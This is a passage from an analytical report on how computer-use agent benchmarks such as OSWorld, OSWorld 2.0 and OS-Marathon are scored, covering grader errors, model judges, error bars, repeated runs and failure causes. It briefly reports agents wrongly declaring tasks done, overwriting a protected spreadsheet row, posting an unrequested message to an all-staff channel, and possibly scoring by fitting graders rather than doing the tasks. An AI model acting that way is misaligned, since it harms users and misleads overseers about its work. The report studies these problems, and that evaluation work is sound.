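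XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release, but users still reported about 300 problems. Many involved correct solutions that nobody had foreseen. One task was to join two data files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second header row. Another was to double-space the first two paragraphs, which left it unclear whether the blank line between them should change too. The lab had also listed customising a code editor's background as impossible, until agents did it by installing an extension. Those agents scored 0 because the grader passed only agents that gave up.

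XLANG Lab mostly fixed such problems by changing the grader rather than the instruction. Where several answers were reasonable, it added reference answers and gave full marks for matching any of them.

### How bad tasks distort a score

The importance of these errors depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that a share q of the tasks can't be passed, however good the agent, and that the agent's score is S. If the grader is right about everything else, then

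share of failures that fall on bad tasks = q / (1 − S)

success rate on the sound tasks = S / (1 − q)

With q at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Score | Share of failures on bad tasks | Success rate on sound tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 11% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 70% | 33% | 78% |
| 85% | 67% | 94% |
| 89% | 91% | 99% |

When an agent scores 12%, roughly the best score in the original OSWorld experiments, only about a ninth of its failures are on bad tasks, so a developer who studies the failures will mostly learn about the agent. When an agent scores 85%, two thirds of its failures are on bad tasks and reveal very little about the agent.

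Bad tasks also make progress look smaller when scores are high. An agent that improves from 80% to 85% appears to have eliminated a quarter of its failures. But if 10 of the original 20 percentage points of failure came from bad tasks that no agent can pass, it has eliminated half of the failures it could avoid.

The data from Cui and colleagues' tests follow this pattern. Cui and colleagues also tested a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the graders passed 81 of its 361 attempts (22.4%). Their accuracy figures imply that people judged about 105 successful. So roughly a tenth of the agent's recorded failures were wrong, compared with more than a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

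Epoch AI's review found serious errors in a tenth of OSWorld's tasks, but an agent can still score above 90%. Yutori's August 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists one system at 90.2%. Some of the flawed tasks have lax graders, which make them easier to pass than they should be. An agent can also guess the intended reading of a vague instruction, and XLANG Lab may have repaired some of the tasks since the review.

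False negatives also lower the highest score an agent can reach, by an amount that varies between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost credit on about 15% of the tasks that people thought it had completed. At that rate, a perfect agent would score only about 85%. The best systems now score higher, so either the graders have improved or newer agents more often solve tasks in ways the graders accept. If the second explanation is right, part of the recent rise in scores came from matching the graders' criteria rather than completing more tasks, but no published comparison separates the two explanations.

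### How XLANG Lab checked OSWorld 2.0

The longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have more valid solutions and more places where a grader can make a mistake, so XLANG Lab checked each task in three stages before release.

First, a coding agent wrote unit tests, which give a grader a known result and check that it returns the expected score. These covered the solutions that the task's author expected. The two annotators who had reviewed the checkpoints then did the whole task independently, which also showed whether the instruction and supplied files were enough to complete it. Finally, several strong agents attempted the task, and the team read their runs to look for solutions that the author hadn't anticipated. If any stage revealed a disagreement, the team revised the task or the grader, and it removed tasks that remained impossible or ambiguous.

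The trial runs are probably the most valuable stage, because agents in the first OSWorld found valid solutions that 400 hours of human checking had missed.

The team also audited the graders separately for false positives and false negatives. To find false positives, people and coding agents looked for ways to score without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route could pass. To find false negatives, they looked for graders that penalised harmless differences in formatting. Where the range of acceptable answers was limited, they made the check more tolerant or gave a model judge a narrow question. Otherwise they tightened the instruction or dropped the task.

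XLANG Lab built or hosted 31 sites of its own, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, to avoid the problems of live websites. For example, a redesign of Gmail can't break a task that uses the lab's copy.

*OSWorld 2.0* also reports how often its model judges agree with human labels. Four judges graded three possible results for each of 20 tasks and matched the human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and the team used it for the published scores.

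Small differences in a model judge's accuracy matter for the strict score. Model judges determine 11.53% of the credit, which would be about three checkpoints per task if all checkpoints had equal weight. If errors were independent, a judge that is right 98.5% of the time would grade all three correctly on about 96% of tasks, while one that is right 93.0% of the time would do so on about 80%.

Dong and colleagues did not audit OSWorld 2.0. If 14% of its recorded failures were false negatives, as in their sample from the original OSWorld, the true strict score of Claude Opus 4.8 would be about 32% instead of 20.6%. The actual error is probably smaller. Opus averages only 43% of the credit on its unfinished tasks, so most of those attempts presumably fell well short, and a grading mistake on one or two checkpoints wouldn't have changed the strict verdict. Auditing the attempts that missed by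 a single checkpoint would take little work and would mostly settle how large the error is.

### Model judges on long tasks

Writing and checking a separate grader for every task takes a lot of work. Using a model to judge whether the agent succeeded, based on the record of its attempt, is easier but can badly distort scores.

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the judge's false negative rate (the share of correct attempts that it fails) and b its false positive rate (the share of incorrect attempts that it passes). Then

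score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

*VeriCUA* (2026) tested a judge on OSWorld attempts and found that it failed 25.0% of the correct attempts and passed 27.9% of the incorrect ones. With those error rates, an agent that completed 12% of tasks would score 34%, and one that completed 85% would score 68%, so the measured difference between them would be 34 points instead of 73. False positives inflate weak agents' scores the most, because those agents have more failures for the judge to pass by mistake.

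A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. Rosset and colleagues tested the judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, against human labels for 140 attempts. With GPT-4o, the judge passed 45% of the failed attempts and rejected 24% of the correct ones. With the newer GPT-5.2, it was mostly stricter, passing 10% of the failed attempts but rejecting 44% of the correct ones. Their redesigned judge passed only 1% of the failed attempts, but it still rejected 32% of the correct ones.

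*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A judge should pass a recording shown with its own instruction and fail it when shown with the other instruction in the pair, even though the work is competent from start to finish. In one example, the instruction called for a logo with a triangular accent, but the 115-step recording shows someone using two drawing programs to make and export a neat logo with a pentagon.

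The benchmark has 523 correct and 850 incorrect cases, with a median length of 121 steps. Lù and colleagues set aside 162 for development and split the rest into 528 hard cases and 683 easier ones, according to how often three open-weight models judged them correctly. The table below gives results for some of the judges. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct work accepted and the share of incorrect work rejected, so a judge that always gave the same answer would get 50%.

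| Judge and method | Correct work accepted (hard cases) | Incorrect work rejected (hard cases) | Balanced accuracy (hard cases) | Balanced accuracy (easier cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, searching the record with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5, reading the whole record at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
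| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole record at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, still rejected more than a quarter of the correct work on the hard cases. Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but made Qwen worse, so letting a judge search the record doesn't reliably improve its verdicts.

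Balanced accuracy also hides differences that would matter a lot in a benchmark. Gemini with tools and Qwen without tools have almost the same balanced accuracy, but on these cases Gemini would give a perfect agent a score of 66% and Qwen would give it 94%. An agent that got every task subtly wrong would score 10% with Gemini and 38% with Qwen.

Judges were especially poor at recognising unwanted side effects. When a recorded run achieved the user's goal but also did something harmful or risky, GPT-5.5 identified the problem as a side effect only 24% of the time, and the other judges with tools did worse. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run that had posted an unrequested message to a company's all-staff channel. Opus also rejected a correct run on the grounds that the files were in a different folder from the one in the instruction, which was wrong according to the reference label.

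In a test of what information a judge needs, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, about the same as chance.

These results probably understate how well model judges would do in ordinary use. Lù and colleagues chose the hard cases because other models had struggled with them, and every incorrect case is a near miss by a competent person. Real agents often fail in more obvious ways, such as getting stuck in a loop. Human reviewers also had trouble with the labels, and dropped 327 of the 850 original recordings from the set of correct examples because they couldn't resolve doubts about whether the work met the instruction.

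Judging is much easier in OSWorld 2.0, where the judges answer only narrow questions about a finished result. That probably explains much of the difference between 98.5% agreement there and 80.9% balanced accuracy on the hard cases here, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

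## Working out the smallest change a score can show

In Yutori's August 2026 copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4%. The 2.6-point gap is about nine tasks, and each score comes from a single run. Before concluding that Fable is better at using a computer, a reader needs to know how easily luck could produce a gap that size.

Luck affects the scores in two ways. The benchmark could have used a different, equally reasonable set of tasks, some of which would have suited Opus better. Agents also behave differently each time they attempt the same task, so a second run would give slightly different scores.

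### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The score is then an estimate of how the agent would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. For a strict score p, written as a fraction, on n tasks,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

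For a single run, this formula covers both kinds of luck. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 has a standard error of 3.9 points and an interval of roughly 13% to 28%. A score of 85% on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified has a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval of 81% to 89%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks, which would be 432 for OSWorld 2.0.

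The formula is optimistic because annotators chose the tasks rather than drawing them at random, and it can't account for a systematic difference between those tasks and the work people do. It also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. A computer-use benchmark with several variants of one task has the same problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

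### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, GPT-5.5 scored 13.0%, which was 7.6 points below Opus 4.8. Its standard error was 3.2 points. For two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(3.9² + 3.2²) ≈ 5.1 points

The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so by this measure the launch scores don't show that Opus 4.8 was the better agent.

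This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. A task that defeats both of them lowers both scores and gives no information about the difference. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each task and working out the standard error from those differences. With strict scoring, the tasks that matter are those that one model finished and the other didn't. If b is the number that only the first model finished, and c the number that only the second finished, then

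standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Opus 4.8 finished about 22 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14. The table shows three ways those tasks could overlap. The last column is calculated as if the models were equally good, which would make each disagreement a coin toss.

| Finished by both | Only by Opus 4.8 | Only by GPT-5.5 | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
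| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 19 | 11 | 5.0 points | 20% |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 3.6 points | 8% |
| 14 | 8 | 0 | 2.5 points | 0.8% |

The first row shows roughly the overlap to expect if the two models' successes were independent. The true overlap is probably larger, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. With the overlap in the last row, the same two scores would be good evidence that Opus 4.8 was better. XLANG Lab released its recorded runs with *OSWorld 2.0*, so anyone could count the overlap. For the original benchmark, Stanford AIMS Lab publishes task-by-task results for 67 agents on the 369 tasks that Xie and colleagues wrote.

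An experiment in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pairing can help. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on OSWorld, then replaced two of the runs with runs on desktops with cosmetic changes. Average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, which is less than one standard error if the two figures are treated as separate scores. But the number of tasks that Claude completed all three times fell by 20, and that drop was statistically significant in a paired test.

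Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. A comparison has an 80% chance of producing a significant result when the true difference between two models is about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. The table applies this rule to single runs of two similar models.

| Benchmark | Typical score | Smallest detectable gap, separate scores | Smallest detectable gap, same tasks, models disagree on 10% |
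| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld-Verified, 361 tasks | 85% | 7.4 points | 4.7 points |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | 20% | 15 points | 8.5 points |

Fable's 2.6-point lead over Opus 5 is well below both figures for OSWorld-Verified. It would be statistically significant only if the two models had different results on fewer than about 23 of the 361 tasks.

Leaderboards make false alarms more likely because they compare many models. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two will appear significantly different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and argues that ranking claims need a correction for the number of comparisons.

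Running fewer tasks saves money but usually makes the scores less precise. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) chose 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks to stand in for the full set. They tested the method on nine models, leaving each one out in turn when choosing the tasks. The subset's scores differed from the full scores by 2.2 points on average. That error is probably low by chance, since subsets of 49 and 51 tasks were off by 4.4 and 4.2 points. Such a subset can correctly rank models whose scores are far apart, but not models whose scores are close.

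### When partial credit reduces the noise

When tasks can earn partial credit, the standard error is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and n is the number of tasks. For a given average, s is largest when every task scores 0 or 1, so fractional scores can only reduce it. But partial credit also raises the average, and s can be larger when the average is near 50% than when it is near 20%.

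Opus 4.8's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 54.8%. The standard error of that score could range from 2.2 points, if every unfinished task earned the same credit, to 4.8 points, if each earned either nearly full credit or none. The strict score's standard error is 3.9 points, which is within that range.

The gap between the models is also smaller with partial credit. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5%, which is 5.3 points behind Opus 4.8, compared with 7.6 points behind on the strict score. Even with the smallest standard errors that these scores allow, a 5.3-point gap is only 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Partial credit doesn't establish which model is better, although a paired analysis might.

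Partial credit helps most when agents fail at different checkpoints, because those mistakes average out within a task. If 27 checkpoints all depend on opening the right file, they pass or fail together and are effectively one observation, so partial credit helps much less.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks, and partial credit made no difference to the variation between runs. With partial credit, four runs scored 91.6% and the fifth 87.6%. In the fifth run, two tasks went from full credit to none, so the strict score also dropped by four points.

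*AgentLens* (2026) gives a more favourable example from coding. Over five runs of one agent, pass/fail checks accounted for 60.5% of the variation in the paper's 100-point quality index, and the graded parts varied less.

### Why very easy and very hard tasks reveal little

Floor and ceiling effects can make a benchmark imprecise even if it has many tasks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes both effects with a simple curve. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of success is

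P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose two agents have abilities of 2 and 3. The last column below shows how many tasks of each difficulty a benchmark would need for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them.

| Task difficulty | Agent with ability 2 | Agent with ability 3 | Gap | Tasks needed |
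| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 95% | 98% | 3 points | about 570 |
| 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points | about 60 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 point | about 1,500 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. As scores approach 0% or 100%, the standard error shrinks, but the gap between the agents' scores shrinks faster. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same point in terms of information, noting that a task can be very informative about agents at one level of ability and nearly useless at another.

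Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra on its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its lowest both scored 91.6% on the 50 OSWorld tasks. On 52 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit included, Astra scored 76.9% and Gemini 35.3%, a gap of more than 40 points that the easier benchmark did not show.

Part of that difference may come from a skill that short tasks don't test, such as keeping track of a long job. The curve can't represent this, because it describes each agent with one number.

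Fitting the curve to real results shows how difficult a benchmark's tasks are. *CWE-bench* (2026) did this for 250 computer-security tasks that each agent attempted four times. The strongest agent was less than 50% likely to solve each of an estimated 66 tasks, so the benchmark could still measure a good deal of improvement. The same method can put several benchmarks on one scale, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used it to estimate task difficulty in 25 benchmarks.

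*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that a task's estimated difficulty can depend on how strict the grader is and whether the task is feasible at all, as well as on the work itself. For example, the OSWorld task about a battery that doesn't exist would look like the hardest task in the benchmark.

### How much a second run changes

Most published scores come from a single run, so they can't show how much results vary between runs. This is true of 55 of the 68 entries in the leaderboard's table of models without extra tools. The leaderboard gives these entries a standard deviation of 0.0, which a reader could easily mistake for perfect consistency.

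Where developers have repeated the benchmark, totals usually move by a point or two. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports two runs of several computer-use agents on the same 278 tasks, and no agent's total changed by more than 1.4 points between runs. Results on individual tasks were less stable. For GPT-5.4 mini, the reported overlap implies that about 25 tasks were passed in only one of the two runs, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out.

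In the largest study of this kind, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software projects. They ran each configuration ten times, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculated that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true improvement of 5 points takes 2 runs per agent, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36.

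Setting a model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) every time, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. In one run, the model then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

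Averaging several runs reduces the noise from variation between runs, but not the noise from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Ten runs reduce the standard error of Agent S3's score from about 2.5 points to 2.1. For GPT-6 Astra on the 50-task subset, five runs reduce it only from 4.7 points to 4.6, because Astra got the same result every time on 48 of the tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues report Astra's score as 90.8 ± 1.8%, but the 1.8 describes only the variation between runs. A developer can use that error bar to judge whether a new prompt helps on these 50 tasks, but it is much too narrow for a claim about desktop work in general.

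Running a benchmark several times and publishing only the best total inflates the score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts can also show how far a user can depend on the agent, though different measures give very different numbers. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averages 62.6% on OSWorld with one attempt per task. If it makes ten attempts and picks the one that looks best, it scores 69.9%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that at least one of ten attempts succeeds on about 78% of tasks, and that all ten succeed on about 36%.

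The chance of at least one success in k tries has the name pass@k, and the chance of success in all k tries is pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly again and again. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

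pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and its tries are independent, its pass@3 is 99% and its pass^3 is 51%. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but it scores 80% on both measures. The last column below shows what pass^k would be if every task had the same chance of success.

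| Agent and benchmark | k | One try | pass@k | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop tasks | 8 | 61% | not given | about 25% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | not given | 35.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | not given | 61.2% | 35% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
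| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 50% |

All these agents are more consistent than the last column predicts, because their failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Astra, the most extreme case, passed 42 tasks every time and failed 6 every time, so letting it try again would hardly help.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. It scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Astra's average would be 0.97. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

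They combined consistency with other measures, such as whether an agent can recover from tool failures and predict when it is likely to be wrong. Across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability in this broader sense improved much less than accuracy. Astra's near-perfect repeatability on short desktop tasks is compatible with that finding, because repeatability is only one part of their measure and the desktop tasks are much easier than the ones they used.

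Some apparent unreliability comes from the benchmark itself, because an agent may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently on each run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the graders check, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three tries rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

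## Interpreting a low score

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score but still left about 86 of the 108 tasks unfinished. An agent can fail a task by doing nothing useful, by doing nearly everything but getting a detail wrong, or by running out of steps while it is still working. The grader can also mark a correctly completed task as a failure. A developer would respond differently in each case, and so should find out which is most common before drawing conclusions from a low score.

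| Possible reason | Where to look | What would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does nothing useful | Partial score, share of attempts that score exactly 0 | Partial score near the floor, many zeros |
| It nearly finishes | Credit on unfinished tasks | Many attempts that fail only one or two checkpoints |
| It runs out of steps | Scores with larger budgets, share of attempts that reach the limit | Scores that keep rising as the budget grows |
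| The task or grader is at fault | Human success rate, a manual check of near misses | People fail too, or reviewers disagree with the grader |

Working down the table in order usually takes the least work. Published scores mostly settle the first two rows, while the last requires reading through attempts. Bad tasks also tend to account for only a small share of the failures when scores are low.

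### Applying this to the launch results

The launch scores below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, except the score for Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning, which comes from the benchmark's leaderboard. All the agents had a limit of 500 steps, but some could send several actions per step and others only one.

| Model | Actions per step | Strict score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
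| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | one | 9.3% | 33.9% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
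| Kimi K2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for credit on unfinished tasks. Opus 4.8's finished tasks, for example, contributed 20.6 points to its partial score of 54.8. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish, for an average credit of 43% (34.2 / 79.4) per unfinished task.

The Claude models and GPT-5.5 did some useful work on the tasks they failed. MiniMax M3 often did none, scoring zero on 44 of the 108 tasks. The paper is inconsistent about how often the stronger models scored zero. Its table of outcomes implies 3 of 107 tasks for Opus 4.7 and 6 of 108 for GPT-5.5, but its text gives rates of 31% and 19%.

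Across the models whose behaviour XLANG Lab analysed, the median score was 0.44 among attempts that earned any credit, including the finished ones, so most failed attempts were missing more than half the credit. An average of 43% therefore doesn't usually seem to mean that the agent almost finished half of those tasks and got nowhere on the rest.

### Two comparisons where the scores disagree

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus finished about 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14. The evidence is thin for XLANG Lab's conclusion that the Claude Opus models' real advantage is turning progress into finished tasks. When Opus 4.7 could send only one action per step, its partial score barely changed, but it finished only 15 tasks, one more than GPT-5.5. A gap of five or six tasks between single runs could also easily be due to luck.

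There is better evidence that the two models fail in different ways. In one task, the agent has to record approved purchases in a workbook while new messages in a team chat keep changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval. GPT-5.5 would need to edit the file more carefully, and Opus 4.7 would need to keep checking the chat.

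Sonnet 4.6 is the odd case in the table because raising its reasoning from medium to maximum increased its partial score by 7.6 points but lowered its strict score by one point. The strict score fell from 10 finished tasks to 9, which is too small a drop to show that more reasoning stops the agent from finishing. There may have been no drop at all, since the paper's breakdown by task length counts 10 finished tasks at the maximum setting.

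The gain in partial credit looks more reliable. On the data company Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, maximum reasoning also led by about six points with budgets of 150 and 300 steps. The extra reasoning probably helped Sonnet get further into its tasks, though not far enough to finish more of them.

### Running out of steps or stopping too soon

GPT-5.5 had the same strict score, 13.0%, with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, so the step limit didn't cause its low score. Opus 4.7's strict score, with one action per step, rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300, but only to 13.9% at 500. Its partial score rose from 39.8% at 300 steps to 49.1% at 500, so more than 500 steps might have helped it a little further.

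XLANG Lab also used GPT-5.5 to label the problems in each attempt, and people checked the labels. One attempt could have several problems.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |
| Stopped too soon or wrongly declared the task done | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Kept retrying without getting anywhere | 56% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
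| Misread or couldn't use what was on the screen | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Possible problem with the scoring or environment | 43% | 40% | 43% | 31% |

Agents stopped too soon, having "wrongly declared the task done", far more often than they ran out of steps. This label partly reflects hindsight, because it also applies to an agent that makes a mistake on step 50, doesn't notice it and carries on to the end. Another label, for a final result that doesn't exactly meet the requirements, applied to 92 of GPT-5.5's 94 unfinished tasks, so it does little to distinguish one failure from another.

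The last row, "possible problem", deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The label also covers expired sessions and environments that reset themselves, so it doesn't establish that the grader was wrong. But Opus 4.7 got this label on 43 tasks. If the model actually finished a tenth of those, its strict score would be about four points higher.

At least one of Opus 4.7's attempts lost credit unfairly. The task was to complete an application for a student visa document. Opus found that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the simulated user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the form. It lost credit only because of how the grader standardised the answers.

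### XLANG Lab's explanation

XLANG Lab argues that agents failed mostly because they forgot requirements, missed information that arrived partway through the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. It attributes few failures to an inability to click or write code. The agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

To test what caused the low scores, the researchers tagged each task with the difficulties it contained, then checked whether the agent had handled each difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it. The last category matters because a zero from an agent that got stuck on step 20 isn't evidence about a difficulty it would have met on step 200. The agents did worst when they had to work out something they hadn't been told, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting sources, or respond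 to changes.

An agent could understand a page perfectly and still fail because it is too slow. In a hotel booking task, for example, the agent has to close an advertisement that moves around the screen. It takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the button may have moved.

### Why the longest tasks scored zero

XLANG Lab divided the tasks into five groups by how long two annotators thought each task would take a skilled person. None of the four models in this comparison finished any of the 17 longest tasks.

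| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

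An agent with a 15% chance of finishing each task would finish none of 17 about 6% of the time, so the true success rate on the longest tasks may not be zero. The general decline is more convincing because it appears in all four models.

These strict scores don't show whether agents also made less progress on the long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes partial scores on the longest tasks as high, but another of its analyses suggests otherwise. On 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours, the average partial score of five models was below 0.3.

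Task length doesn't fully explain low scores either. Of the tasks people can do in under half an hour, 44% were just as hard for the agents by that measure, and the models averaged above 0.7 on only 11%. Many of the hard ones involved things people find easy, such as checking by eye whether an edited video looks right.

### When nearly every agent scores zero

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai et al., 2026) found a clear floor effect when it tested eight agents on 100 repetitive office jobs, such as entering a pile of receipts in an expense form or recording the marks for a class's exam papers. Five of the agents finished none of the jobs, and GPT-5.4 did best, with 11.53%. People finished 82.62%, so broken tasks are unlikely to explain the agents' low scores.

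The researchers also counted how many individual fields the agents filled in correctly, and how many subtasks (one complete receipt, for example).

| Agent | Fields | Subtasks | Whole tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.9% | 7.4% | 0% |
| UiPath with Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9% | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
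| People | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

UiPath's agent has a whole-task score almost as low as o3's, but it filled in more than six times as many fields correctly. Small differences between the columns aren't reliable, though. People appear to have finished a larger share of tasks than of subtasks, which is impossible if finishing a task requires getting every subtask right and all tasks count equally.

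Wu and colleagues split the benchmark into jobs that take a person up to 100 steps and jobs that take 100 to 200. GPT-5.4's field accuracy was almost as high on the longer jobs (66.5%) as on the shorter ones (70.1%), but it finished only 6.8% of the longer jobs, compared with 16.2% of the shorter ones. A longer job has more places where a small error can make the whole job fail. This probably also explains part of why OSWorld 2.0 scores fall as tasks get longer.

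Agents also tended to stop early. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered two of the five supporting documents and wrote an email to the insurer but never sent it. To address this, Wu and colleagues added a coordinator to Agent S2.5 that assigned one subtask at a time, so the agent couldn't leave out the rest. Its subtask score fell from 25.3% to 16.0%, because when one worker made errors in the shared form, the next had no information about what had happened and made the form worse.

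When the agent was instead given a recording of a person doing a few of the subtasks, its score rose to 41.2%. So not knowing how to do each subtask was probably a bigger problem than forgetting to continue. An experiment like this is better evidence than labels on failed attempts, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect.

### The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam

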